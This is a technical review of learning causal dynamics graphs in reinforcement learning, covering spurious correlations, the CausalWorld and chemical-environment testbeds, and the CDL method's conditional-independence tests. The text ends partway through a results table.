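# Learning the Causal Structure of Environment Dynamics in Reinforcement Learning

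## Background: dynamics, causal graphs and spurious correlations

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment changes, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it learns which actions lead to high reward. Some agents also learn a dynamics model (often called a "world model"), which predicts what happens next given the current situation and a possible action. The agent can then plan, or practise on simulated experience, without having to try everything in the real environment. Both uses depend on accurate predictions, including in situations that differ from those in the training data. One line of research tries to make such predictions reliable by also learning which parts of the environment directly affect which others.

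### States, actions and the graph of one step

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on earlier history. A dynamics model has to learn the transition probability.

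This definition gives a state no internal structure, so a state could be just a label, such as number 4,017 out of a million. A factored state is a list of named components, called state variables, such as joint angles, colours or positions. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example with a robot, two doors that it can open, and a clock on the wall. If we leave out the robot's position, the state has three variables: the angle of door A, the angle of door B and the time C on the clock.

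The dynamics graph has A, B, C and the action a in a column on the left, and the next-step values A′, B′ and C′ in a column on the right. An edge connects something on the left to something on the right if the first directly affects the second. The next angle of each door, A or B, depends on that door's current angle and the robot's action, while the clock depends only on itself, so the graph has five of twelve possible edges. The parents of a next-step variable are the variables and actions with an edge into it, so the parents of A′ are A and a.

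The graph licenses a shorter formula for the transition probability:

P(A′, B′, C′ | A, B, C, a) = p(A′ | A, a) · p(B′ | B, a) · p(C′ | C)

In general, P(s′ | s, a) is written as the product, over all state variables j, of p(s′ⱼ | parents of s′ⱼ). This makes two simplifications. First, using one term per variable requires the next values to be independent of each other given the current state and action. A gust of wind that slams two doors at once would violate this, unless wind is itself a state variable. Second, each term drops the inputs that are not parents of s′ⱼ. Causal dynamics learning is concerned with this second simplification. Many ordinary models also predict each variable separately, but they feed every input into every prediction.

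This graph is global, meaning that it has an edge if the influence occurs in at least one situation. A robot hand moves a cube only while touching it, so a sparser, local graph may hold most of the time.

### What time order settles

Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2012), in *Causal Inference on Time Series using Structural Equation Models*, recall that conditional independence tests on passively collected data recover a causal graph only up to a class of graphs that imply the same independencies. For example, if all we know is that X and Y are correlated, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" fit the data equally well.

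Timestamps remove most of this ambiguity, because effects do not precede their causes. Loranchet and Assaad (2025), in *Orientability of Causal Relations in Time Series using Summary Causal Graphs*, describe a standard discovery algorithm that starts by pointing every edge between different times from past to present. Only edges between variables at the same instant can end up without a direction. In a dynamics graph every edge runs from one step to the next, so all the directions are known. The remaining task is to decide which edges exist, which means answering 110 yes-or-no questions for ten state variables and one action. Each has the form that Clive Granger proposed for economic time series in 1969: does the past of this variable help to predict that one, given the past of all the others?

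The convenience depends on the assumption that nothing acts within a single time step. Suppose a robot records its surroundings twice a second and pushes a red cube into a blue one between two records. The blue cube's new position depends on where the red cube went during the interval, not on where it was at the start. *seq2cause* (2026), a method for finding causes in event sequences, rules out same-time effects on the grounds that apparent simultaneity often comes from coarse time steps, logging resolution or batching. *Learning Causal Structure of Time Series using Best Order Score Search* (2026) permits same-time edges because the time resolution may be too low. Permitting them brings back the ambiguity about which way an edge points. *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023) gives a pair of models in which X and Y share one random draw at each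 step. X drives Y in one model and Y drives X in the other, but both produce the same joint distribution, so no amount of data could distinguish them.

Time order also doesn't protect against unrecorded causes. Peters and colleagues simulated a hidden series Z that affects X after one step and Y after two. Past values of X therefore help predict Y, and both Granger's method and a later linear method wrongly inferred an edge from X to Y. Their own method, which checks whether its fitted model leaves independent residuals, gave no answer. Wang and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the agent observes the full state.

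### Dense models and spurious correlations

A dense model is a dynamics model in which every next-step variable may depend on every current variable and on the action. An ordinary fully connected neural network is dense, and Wang and colleagues note that most agents with a learned model use a model of this kind. In the room with two doors, a dense model predicts door A's next state from door A, door B, the clock and the action.

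A dense network can represent the true dynamics by learning to ignore the clock, but training only optimises its fit to the collected data, in which the clock may help prediction. Suppose the robot collected its data by opening door A in the mornings and door B in the afternoons. The time then correlates with the action and with both angles, and the network can rely on it slightly without losing accuracy on those data. Such a link is a spurious correlation, a statistical association that does not come from a direct effect and can vanish when conditions change. Deng and colleagues trace these correlations to either a common cause of both variables that has not been accounted for or selection of the data on a common effect of the two. Coincidence adds more of them in a finite dataset.

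The damage appears under distribution shift, when the states, actions or mechanisms met in use differ from those met in training. If the robot works at night, the dense model's prediction for door A may go wrong because that hour was absent from training, even though the hour has no effect on the door. A model that predicts A′ from A and a alone cannot make this mistake. The factorization also limits how much of the model needs repair when a mechanism changes. If somebody stops the clock, only the term p(C′ | C) changes, and the two door terms remain valid. Deng and colleagues describe this as a general property of causal factorizations, whose parts are separate mechanisms, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. The right parents do not guarantee a good prediction, however. A model of door A trained only on angles up to 40 degrees may still fail at 80.

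A model can fit its training data perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose the position x of a lever sets a door's next angle y′, so that y′ = x. A gauge next to the lever has reading z. The gauge has no effect on the door, but it shows the lever's position throughout the training data, so z = x in every row. On this data, the linear model ŷ = w₁x + w₂z predicts (w₁ + w₂)x, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Minimum-norm regression picks the pair with the smallest w₁² + w₂², which is w₁ = w₂ = 1/2. Gradient descent from zero reaches the same weights, because the two inputs are identical and so both weights receive the same updates.

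At test time the lever stays at x = 1 and somebody knocks the gauge from 1 to 3, but the door still goes to 1.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Training error | Prediction at x = 1, z = 1 | Prediction at x = 1, z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true mechanism | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2), minimum norm | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1), gauge only | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Moving z by 2 shifted the minimum-norm prediction by 1, when it should not have shifted. Held-out data from the same source would not have revealed this error, because the gauge agrees with the lever there too.

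A method built to find parents does no better on these data. Once x is known, z does not help to predict y′, and once z is known, x does not help either, because z contains all the information in x. A procedure that runs both tests and drops every variable that fails would conclude that neither is a parent of y′. A penalty on the number of inputs would cut the model down to one variable, but it would not favor x over z. The data violate faithfulness, the assumption that they show no independencies beyond those the graph implies. The true graph has an edge from x to y′, yet y′ is independent of x given z. Wang and colleagues give a related caution that their own assumptions exclude redundant state variables, such as the position of a robot arm's hand in a state that also lists the arm's joint angles.

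Adding a single row with x = 1, z = 3, y′ = 1 to the data would determine the weights, because the equations w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 have only one solution, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0. Real data usually fall between these extremes. Suppose that the gauge differs from the lever by random jitter with standard deviation 0.01, and that the door's angle has noise with standard deviation 0.1. The standard error of the estimate of w₂ is then roughly 10/√n for n observations. With a hundred rows it is 1, too large to distinguish a weight of 0 from a weight of 1/2, and reducing it to 0.1 takes ten thousand rows.

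### What an agent can set for itself

An agent has an advantage over a statistician with a fixed table in telling causes from spurious correlations, because it can act to get new data. In causal terms, acting is a form of intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of letting the environment determine it. Deng and colleagues distinguish hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant, from soft ones, which change how the variable is determined but keep some of its dependence on other things. An agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is a soft intervention on the action, because the agent chooses the action but lets the choice depend on the state.

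The action is also the only variable in an MDP that the agent sets directly. The agent influences the other variables through the edges leaving the action, which go to only some of them. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which an administrator looks after four computers in a ring. Each computer's chance of working at the next step depends on its own status and that of the machine before it. A working computer stays up with probability 0.95 if the machine before it is working, and 0.475 if that machine has failed. If the administrator reboots machine 2, it will be working at the next step with probability 1, whatever the status of the machine before it. The terms for the other three machines do not change. The reboot is an intervention on one variable, which overrides that variable's usual parents and leaves the rest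 of the graph intact.

The robot can push either door at random moments, which breaks the link between the hour and the action. But it can't set the clock to three in the morning, so it must wait until then to collect data for that hour. The limits are tighter with the lever and the gauge. If the gauge is wired to the lever, every random push produces another row in which z = x. Only moving the gauge directly or breaking the wire would produce a row in which they differ. Random exploration therefore does not always remove spurious correlations. Deng and colleagues make the same point about recommender systems. They note that an agent that learns from its own actions correctly measures the effects of its recommendations, but can still come to rely on clickbait wording if the items people clicked on in training always happened to have it.

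### Older roots, and another sense of "causal"

The graph is much older than its use against distribution shift. *Relational Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2011) credits the dynamic Bayesian network to Dean and Kanazawa in 1989. This model describes a changing system with one network for the starting state and a second, two-slice network for the step from one moment to the next. Boutilier and others applied the idea to decision problems in 1995 as the factored MDP. Guestrin and colleagues (2003, posted online in 2011) used such graphs to plan approximately in problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. Local graphs also have a forerunner, in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 1996, posted online in 2013). In its example, a variable X has three binary parents, U, V and W, which would ordinarily require eight distributions. When U is true, V and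 W make no difference to X, so at most five are needed, and the edges from V and W are "vacuous" in that context. Most of this work took the graph as given and used it to save memory and computation. Learning the graph from experience also came up early. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) considers an MDP with unknown dynamics and represents them with a separate graph for each action.

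A neighbouring field uses the word "causal" for a different problem. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) is largely about what an agent can learn when unobserved factors influence both the actions in its data and their outcomes. Hospital records are the standard example. A patient's wealth may affect both the treatment they get and how well they recover, and if the records omit wealth, the treatment looks better or worse than it is. Researchers in this field study whether they can recover the effect of an action from such records, and how to combine the records with new experiments. They also study counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened under another choice.

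Causal dynamics learning mostly assumes that the agent sees the whole state. Nothing hidden then influences both action and outcome, so the probability of s′ given state s is the same whether action a is observed or forced. A dense model with plenty of data can therefore correctly predict what actions do in the states it was trained on. "Causal" here refers more narrowly to which observed variables directly affect the next values of which others. If an important variable is missing from the state, the learned graph may contain false edges, as in the simulation with the hidden series Z.

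## CausalWorld and other testbeds for measuring generalization

Researchers can check a learned dynamics graph in three ways. If they built the simulator around a known graph, they can count the edges that a method correctly identified, missed or wrongly added. They can change the conditions and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Or they can let the agent act under the changed conditions and count how often it completes its task. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. As the previous section noted, a model with the correct parents can still predict poorly. An agent can also complete a task while mispredicting something irrelevant to it. Few testbeds support all three measurements.

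### CausalWorld: blocks, ranges and protocols

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble et al., 2020) is a testbed for measuring task success under distribution shift. It simulates the TriFinger, a three-fingered robot that moves blocks around a small arena. The physical robot's design is public and a laboratory can build one for about $5,000, so a policy learned in the simulator could in principle run on hardware. At each step the agent sends nine numbers, three per finger, which can be joint positions, joint torques or fingertip positions.

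Every task asks the robot to fill a goal shape with blocks, and the robot has ten seconds per block. The score is fractional success, the share of the goal's volume that the blocks occupy at the end. In pushing, the simplest family, the goal lies on the floor. In picking it hangs in the air, and in pick and place a fixed obstacle stands between the block and the goal. In a fourth family the robot must stack two blocks. The remaining four use more blocks, up to arbitrary heaps that the simulator creates by dropping blocks and letting them settle. The agent sees either camera images or a list of named values such as joint positions and block velocities. The list suits methods that learn dynamics graphs, because most of them start from named state variables.

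In CausalWorld, a user can intervene on nearly everything in the scene, including gravity, friction, colours, block sizes, the masses of the blocks and the robot's links, starting positions and the goal. Ahmed and colleagues divide each variable's range into space A, for training, and space B, for testing outside the training range.

| Variable (simulator units) | Space A | Space B |
|---|---|---|
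| Block mass | 0.015 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.1 |
| Block side length | 0.055 to 0.075 | 0.075 to 0.095 |
| Block's distance from the centre | 0 to 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Floor friction | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Vertical gravity | −10 to −7 | −7 to −4 |
| Each colour channel | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |

The two ranges touch, so a block just inside B is almost the same as one just inside A. B also lies on only one side of A, so a test in space B measures how well an agent handles heavier blocks and rougher floors, but not lighter blocks or smoother floors.

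Twelve standard protocols, P0 to P11, draw on these ranges. Each protocol samples new values for certain variables at the start of every episode and keeps the rest at their defaults. The agent plays 200 episodes, and its score is the mean fractional success at the last step.

| Protocol | Variables that change | Space |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | none | A |
| P1 | block mass | A |
| P2 | block mass | B |
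| P3 | block size | A |
| P4 | block pose | A |
| P5 | goal pose | A |
| P6 | block pose, goal pose | B |
| P7 | block pose, goal pose, block mass | A |
| P8 | block pose, goal pose, block mass | B |
| P9 | block pose, goal pose, block mass, floor friction | B |
| P10 | all | A |
| P11 | all | B |

Only five protocols set any variable outside space A, and only P2 does so for a single variable. If an agent fails on P6, we can't tell from the score alone whether the new block positions or the new goals caused the failure. Comparing P8 with P9 isolates the effect of friction, the only variable that differs between them, but no protocol isolates the effect of colour.

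### The baseline experiment

Ahmed and colleagues trained agents on pushing, picking, pick and place, and stacking two blocks. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3), which are model-free, meaning they learn a policy without learning a dynamics model. They trained PPO for up to 100 million steps and the other two for 10 million. Training with the overlap score as the only reward led to no success, so they designed a denser reward by hand. For pushing, it rewards the agent when the fingertips move toward the block (weight 750) or the block moves toward the goal (weight 250), and penalises movement away.

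Each agent followed one of three training curricula:

- Curriculum 0 repeated the default task without changes.
- Curriculum 1 sampled a new goal position and orientation from space A in every episode.
- Curriculum 2 sampled all variables from space A in every episode.

With five random seeds for each combination of task, algorithm and curriculum, this made 180 agents.

On their training tasks, the agents learned to handle a single block given enough experience, but none learned to stack two blocks. Their stacking scores stayed below 0.5, which means they only pushed the lower block into place. Under curriculum 2, the agents rarely had significant success, even after 100 million steps.

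Ahmed and colleagues plot the protocol scores as bars without printing the values, and describe the pushing results in words. Agents from curriculum 0 did well on P0, their training task, and on P4, where the block starts in new places, although it had always started in the same place during training. They attribute the P4 result to exploration, since an agent that pushes a block around during training sees it in many positions. The same agents did poorly on P5, where the goal moves, because their goal had never moved in training. Agents from curriculum 1, which trains under P5's conditions, handled new goals robustly and otherwise scored much like those from curriculum 0. Agents from curriculum 2 had learned nothing useful for pushing, so the extra variety in their training gave them no advantage.

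Curriculum 2 failed, possibly because the agents needed more data or because no single strategy works for all the sampled values. The agent can't observe the randomized parameters, so it has to push a heavy block and a light one without knowing which it has. Unobserved changes in mass and friction are also a problem for methods that learn dynamics graphs and assume a fully observed state, as Wang and colleagues do, because they violate that assumption.

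The baseline agents generalized mainly to changes in variables that had varied in their own experience. These results don't show whether knowing the dynamics graph would help, since none of the 180 agents learned a dynamics model. CausalWorld also has no standard score for recovering a graph.

### Later work on CausalWorld

*Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (He, Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) tests CausalCF on all twelve protocols. CausalCF first trains a network to answer counterfactual questions. The network receives 30 steps of an episode and the starting state of an altered episode, then predicts how the altered episode will unfold. The alterations change the goal shape and the block's mass. Training reduces the gap between these predictions and the simulator's results. The network's internal summary, a vector of numbers, then becomes an extra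 input to a SAC agent. This vector has no edges between variables, so CausalCF does not learn a dynamics graph.

He and colleagues compared four agents on pushing. A plain SAC agent trained on the default task passed 0.9 fractional success in about 1.5 million steps. A second SAC agent, given a new goal in every episode, reached only about 0.8 after 7 million. Adding the vector brought this second agent up to the plain agent's level, despite the harder training. The full version of CausalCF also retrains the vector every 500,000 steps, and it equalled or beat the other three agents on 10 of the 12 protocols. In a second experiment, an agent that learned picking with the vector from pushing passed 0.9 in training, against about 0.8 for an agent without it. The agent with the vector equalled or beat the other on 8 of the 12 protocols.

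These counts include ties and don't show how large the differences were. It is also unclear what the vector contributes. From He and colleagues' description, the agent seems to receive the same vector with every observation until the next retraining. If so, the agent can't use it to tell whether the block in front of it is heavy or light. All four agents did worse in space B than in space A, and worse when the block's starting pose changed. The last result is surprising given the good P4 scores in the original baselines. He and colleagues trained for 7 million steps, compared with 10 million for SAC in the original experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

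Other researchers have used CausalWorld to study policies, curricula and visual representations. *Learning Multi-Objective Curricula for Robotic Policy Learning* (2021) compares curriculum methods on five CausalWorld tasks. In *Exploring CausalWorld*, Wang (2024) studied how to transfer a pushing policy between settings. Wang tried several kinds of image encoder, but every attempt to train from camera images failed, so the experiments used the list of named values instead.

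*Do-JEPA* (2026), a study of world models that learn from images and actions, uses the pushing task with its own test splits. The data are pairs of short clips that start from the same moment and differ only in the first command, and the model has to tell whether that difference changes how far the block moves. In the training data, a visual cue correlates with the answer at about 0.9. One test split reverses the correlation to about −0.9 and leaves the physics unchanged. A second uses heavier blocks and different friction, and makes the cue uninformative. A third reverses the cue and changes the physics together. These splits directly test whether a model relies on spurious correlations, whereas the standard protocols only move variables to new ranges. But the second split changes two things at once, as the paper acknowledges, so a drop in accuracy there could have more than one cause. The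 scene also contains only one block, so it can't be used to test whether a model finds the right direct influences among objects.

A limited search of arXiv up to October 2026 found no method that learns a dynamics graph and reports results on CausalWorld's twelve protocols, though CausalCF comes closest.

### The chemical environment

Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that existing environments had one fixed, complicated causal graph, which made it hard to tell why a method failed. Their chemical environment lets the user choose the graph. It contains a few objects (five in most experiments) with fixed shapes and positions, each in one of five colours. An action sets one object to a chosen colour. The environment then draws a new colour for each of that object's descendants in the graph,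 using the descendant's own probability table, which depends on the colours of its parents.

Ke and colleagues test three types of graph:

- In a collider, the other objects all point to one object, so recolouring an object affects at most one other.
- In a chain, each object points to the next, so recolouring the first can change all the others.
- In a full graph, each object points to every later one.

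With five objects, the collider and the chain each have four edges, while the full graph has ten. Comparing the collider with the chain therefore varies the length of the cause-effect path while keeping the number of edges fixed.

The environment also has the same-time effects that dynamics graphs leave out, because all the descendants change colour at once. In a chain from object 1 to object 2 to object 3, object 3's new colour may depend on object 2's new colour, so the product formula for the transition probability fails. A method that only looks for edges from one step to the next could find that the action affects both objects but find no edge from object 2 to object 3. Its graph would be correct about the step-to-step dynamics but would not match the chain. Scoring graph recovery here therefore requires deciding which graph counts as the true one.

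### Four kinds of model compared

Ke and colleagues compared four models that encode images as vectors and predict the encoding of the next image. The autoencoder represents the whole scene as one vector and predicts the next vector with an ordinary network. The variational autoencoder does the same but adds a penalty that keeps the vectors close to a fixed distribution. The graph neural network uses a separate vector for each object and models interactions between pairs of objects. The modular model also uses a vector for each object, but predicts each one with its own network, which can take all the other objects into account at once.

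To measure task success, they took a starting state, applied random actions to produce a target state, and asked the agent to reach it. The agent tried each possible action in its learned model and took the one with the highest predicted immediate reward. These are the success rates for targets ten actions away:

| | Collider | Chain | Full graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
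| Variational autoencoder | 0.020 | 0.073 | 0.053 |
| Graph neural network | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Autoencoder | 0.477 | 0.227 | 0.243 |
| Modular model | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.287 |
| Replaying the original actions | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The last row shows the result of repeating the actions that created the target. Ke and colleagues call this the optimal policy, but colour changes are random, so the same actions often produce different colours. The modular model beat this policy on the full graph by reacting to the colours that came up.

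The modular model had the highest success rate on every graph and at every distance tested. Ke and colleagues conclude that modular structure helps, especially on the more complex graphs. Their results support the first claim better than the second. The modular model beat the plain autoencoder by 22 percentage points on the collider, the easiest graph, but by only 1 point on the chain and 4 on the full graph. The graph neural network did worse than the autoencoder on all three graphs, despite having separate object vectors.

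None of these models learns a dynamics graph. The modular model gives each object its own network, but each network can use every object, so the model is dense in the sense used here. The comparison therefore gives evidence about whether dividing a model by object helps, but not about whether removing inputs helps.

### When a prediction score misleads

Ke and colleagues also found that a model could score well on hits at rank 1, a common measure of prediction, and still plan badly. Hits at rank 1 is how often the true next state is the nearest to the predicted encoding among a large collection of encoded states. In an early version of the chemical environment, the objects started in new random positions in each episode, and models scored almost perfectly on this measure but did very badly at reaching target colours. Hardly any two states in the collection shared the same layout, so a model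 could pick out the right one by remembering where the objects were, without learning any edges. When the researchers fixed the positions across episodes, the scores fell sharply.

Their second environment, in which heavier blocks push lighter ones, shows the same problem. In one test there were three blocks whose shade revealed their weight, and training pulled each prediction towards the true next encoding and pushed it away from others. The modular model identified the right state ten steps ahead 91% of the time, compared with 72% for the graph neural network. In planning, however, the graph neural network reached 66% of the targets ten actions away, with very large differences between runs, while the modular model reached only 7%. With five such blocks, no model reached more than 1%.

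The block environment also tests prediction under shift, by changing the shades so that the test graph is similar but not identical to the training graph. With three blocks, the ten-step ranking score fell from 91% to 46% for the modular model, from 72% to 45% for the graph neural network, and from 34% to 19% for the autoencoder. The two models with a vector per object still scored higher, but they lost roughly as large a share of their scores as the autoencoder did. With five blocks, their scores did not fall (from 52% to 56% for the modular model and from 50% to 55% for the graph neural network), while the autoencoder's fell from 45% to 35%. The evidence that dividing a model by object protects it against this shift is therefore mixed.

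Because the chemical environment's graph is known, later researchers have also used the environment to measure how accurately methods recover the graph. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) compares learned graphs with the true ones in three versions of the environment. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) uses versions in which the graph switches with the state of the objects, for example between a full graph and a chain, so they can test how well methods learn local graphs. Results on some version of this environment have been published for most of the methods in the following sections, including CDL and FCDL.

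### Testbeds from 2025 and 2026

Recent testbeds mostly offer either a known causal structure or a controlled shift in an agent's task. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides realistic simulated images together with the true variables and causal relations behind them, and users can change the relations to fit a method's assumptions. It evaluates methods that try to recover the variables from the images, a step that most dynamics-graph methods skip because they start with the variables given.

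*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, introduces eleven small environments. One adds features to standard control tasks; these features reveal the best action during training but become noise at test time. Another changes the length or weight of the pole in CartPole, a task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The survey reports substantial gains in robustness for causal methods, with 95% confidence intervals over three to five seeds. But it tests these methods on environments built to isolate the problems they address, so the gains may not carry over to tasks designed by others. The environment with added features also tests only whether a policy relies on a shortcut, and a method can pass that test without learning how the environment works.

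*stable-worldmodel* (2026) is a software platform that brings many existing environments under one interface and lets users vary colours, lighting, textures, masses and friction one at a time. It scores world models by how often an agent that plans with them succeeds. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) uses a similar design for models that represent a scene as separate objects. In two tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and moving cubes, it trains each model on one visual appearance and tests it with one factor changed, such as an object's colour or size, the camera or the lighting.

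Changes in appearance and changes in physics test different parts of a learned dynamics model. A model with the right causal parents and direct access to the state variables would ignore a block's colour. If an image-based model fails when the colour changes, the fault may therefore lie in how it extracts state from the image rather than in its dynamics. A change in mass or friction alters the mechanism itself. The graph may still have the right edges, but the function learned for the block's motion no longer fits, so the model will fail unless it adapts.

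## CDL: finding one graph by conditional independence tests

Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), which Wang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022, learns a global dynamics graph from an agent's own experience. To decide whether the clock on the wall affects door A, CDL compares two predictions of the door's next angle. One uses the action and every current variable, and the other uses all of these except the clock. If the two predictions are about equally good, CDL leaves out the edge from the clock to the door. It tests every possible edge this way, and the edges it keeps form the graph.

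### Why one test per edge is enough

Methods that search for causes in arbitrary data may have to test the same pair of variables many times, holding a different set of other variables fixed each time, because fixing the wrong variable can create a dependence instead of removing one. Wang and colleagues prove that a dynamics graph needs only one test per edge, given five assumptions:

- A1: Variables are conditionally independent exactly when the graph implies it. This combines the causal Markov condition with faithfulness.
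- A2: The agent observes the whole state, and the past affects the next state only through the current state and action.
- A3: Every state variable directly affects its own next value.
- A4: No variable affects another within the same time step or backwards in time.
- A5: Given the current state and action, the next values of the variables are independent of each other.

By the theorem, the graph has an edge from sᵢ, the current value of one variable, to s′ⱼ, the next value of another, if sᵢ helps to predict s′ⱼ given the action and all the other current variables. The test for an edge from the action to s′ⱼ conditions on the whole current state.

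The proof is by contradiction. If sᵢ helped to predict s′ⱼ without an edge between them, something earlier must have influenced both. If that common cause is a state variable, its influence on s′ⱼ passes through the current state, which the test already holds fixed. A hidden cause that persists over time would contradict A2, because the agent would no longer observe the whole state. The remaining possibility is a hidden event that happens once, such as a gust of wind that moves door A now and door B one step later. By A3, door A's current angle depends on its previous angle as well as on the gust, so anyone who knew both angles could infer whether a gust had blown and predict door B better than from the current state alone. This contradicts A2, under which past states can't improve the prediction.

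The theorem proves only that a dependence implies an edge. The converse, that every edge produces a measurable dependence, requires the faithfulness assumption, which the lever and the gauge violated.

### Turning the test into two predictions

CDL measures dependence by conditional mutual information (CMI), the average amount that one variable tells about another, given the remaining variables. Write "rest" for the action together with all current variables except sᵢ. Then

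CMI = average of log [ p(sᵢ, s′ⱼ | rest) / ( p(sᵢ | rest) · p(s′ⱼ | rest) ) ]

The top of this fraction equals p(sᵢ | rest) · p(s′ⱼ | sᵢ, rest), so the term p(sᵢ | rest) cancels. Since sᵢ and the rest together make up the full state and action, this leaves

CMI = average of log [ p(s′ⱼ | s, a) / p(s′ⱼ | rest) ]

The cancelled term describes how the current variables correlate with each other, which can be hard to learn. Without it, CDL needs only two predictors of the next value, a full one and one that lacks sᵢ. If the full predictor gave probability 0.9 to the value that occurred and the reduced one gave it 0.5, that transition contributes log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, to the average.

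CMI is zero exactly when the two variables are conditionally independent. *Tensor Network Moral Graph Recovery of Discrete Probability Distributions* (2026) also equivalently defines CMI as the mutual information within each situation, averaged over all situations. An estimate from finite data is almost never exactly zero, so CDL draws an edge only when the estimate reaches a threshold ε.

### One network instead of hundreds

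CDL trains d networks for d state variables, one for each next-step variable, and each network can leave out any of its inputs. Training a separate reduced predictor for every candidate edge would take about d² networks, or more than 500 for the 23-variable robot environment described below.

Each network converts every input separately into a list of numbers, called features. It takes the largest number at each position across the lists and predicts the next value from these maximums. For example, if the network for door A converts the door's angle into (2, −1, 0), the clock into (1, 3, −2) and the action into (0, 1, 4), the maximums are (2, 3, 4). To leave out the clock, CDL replaces the clock's features with minus infinity, so they are never the largest, and the maximums become (2, 1, 4). In the experiments, the lists had 64 or 128 numbers.

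Training maximises the sum of three log-likelihoods for each next-step variable. One comes from the network with all its inputs, one from the network with a single randomly chosen input removed, and one from the network with only the parents inferred so far. CDL uses the first two to estimate CMI and the third to train the model that the agent will use. It estimates CMI on the 10% of the data held out from training, so a coincidence found only in the training data does not count as a dependence.

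The full predictor trains at every update, but the predictor without the clock trains only when the random draw removes the clock, about once in 23 updates with 23 variables. If the reduced predictor is undertrained as a result, the missing variable would look more important than it is, and CDL would draw a false edge. The results below suggest that this rarely happened.

### Rewarding the agent for finding missing edges

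The data must also contain the interactions that the graph should describe. In the more complex of its two main environments, CDL therefore trains a separate policy to collect data, with the reward

tanh( τ · Σⱼ log [ p̂(s′ⱼ | s, a) / p̂(s′ⱼ | parents of s′ⱼ) ] )

Here p̂ is a learned prediction, τ is a scaling factor, and tanh keeps the reward between −1 and 1. The reward is higher when the dense prediction beats the prediction from the inferred parents, which usually means the graph is missing an edge. But this only works if the dense predictor has already learned the effect. If neither predictor has learned what happens when the robot's hand hits an obstacle, they will be equally wrong, and the reward will not encourage the agent to explore those collisions.

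Wang and colleagues tested the reward in a simulated manipulation task. A robot arm works at a table with a red cube it can move, a green cube fixed in place and a blue cube that drifts at random. Three markers that the arm can't touch also drift about the table. The state has 23 variables: three for the hand's position, two for the gripper and three for each of the six objects. The agent collected data by choosing among ready-made skills such as reaching, grasping and pushing.

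With the same amount of data, CDL classified 90.2% of the candidate edges correctly using this reward and 89.1% when the agent chose skills at random, a difference of about six edges. A curiosity reward, which rewards the agent for prediction errors, gave 88.9%, because the agent kept moving the red cube, whose motion is hard to predict, and neglected the other two. CDL found 61.2% of the true edges with its own reward and 59.3% with random choice. The benefit of the reward is uncertain, because the share of true edges found with random choice varied by about four points between runs, and Wang and colleagues ran each condition only three times.

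### The alternative: a learned sparsity mask

A year earlier, Wang, Xiao and colleagues had learned the graph with a sparsity mask in *Task-Independent Causal State Abstraction*. During training, the method turns each candidate edge on with its own probability p, and multiplies the corresponding input by one if the edge is on or zero if it is off. It maximises the log-likelihood of the data minus a penalty λ for each edge that is on. After training, it keeps the edges whose p exceeds 0.5.

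For a single edge, with everything else held fixed, let G be the average gain in log-likelihood from having the input. Raising p by a small amount changes the objective by that amount times (G − λ), so training pushes p towards 1 if G is larger than λ and towards 0 if it is smaller. With ideal predictors, G is also a conditional mutual information, but it conditions only on the inputs that the mask keeps. The penalty λ therefore plays the same role as CDL's threshold ε.

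A strong but rare effect has a small average gain, so a large λ removes it. A spurious correlation can slightly improve the fit to the training data at every step, so a small λ keeps it. If the spurious correlation has the larger average gain, no value of λ gives the right graph. In the manipulation task, Wang and colleagues found both errors in the same runs. The mask kept spurious inputs for predicting the markers, which move all the time, and dropped the fixed cube as an input for predicting the robot's hand, which the cube blocks only occasionally.

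The mask still gave some protection against distribution shift. In the 2021 experiments, Wang and colleagues moved the markers from the table to the ground, where they had never been in training, and measured how well the model predicted everything else. With all three markers moved, the masked model's average log-likelihood fell from 10.7 to 10.2, while a dense model with the same architecture fell from 11.0 to 1.3.

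### How accurate the graphs are

For the 2022 comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the mask the same network architecture as CDL and tested both methods in the manipulation task and the chemical environment, with ten objects instead of the usual five. Accuracy is the share of candidate edges classified correctly, and recall is the share of true edges found. Each figure is the mean of three runs with different random seeds.

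| | CDL accuracy | Mask accuracy | CDL recall | Mask recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, collider | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 89.1% |
| Chemical, chain | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 94.2% |
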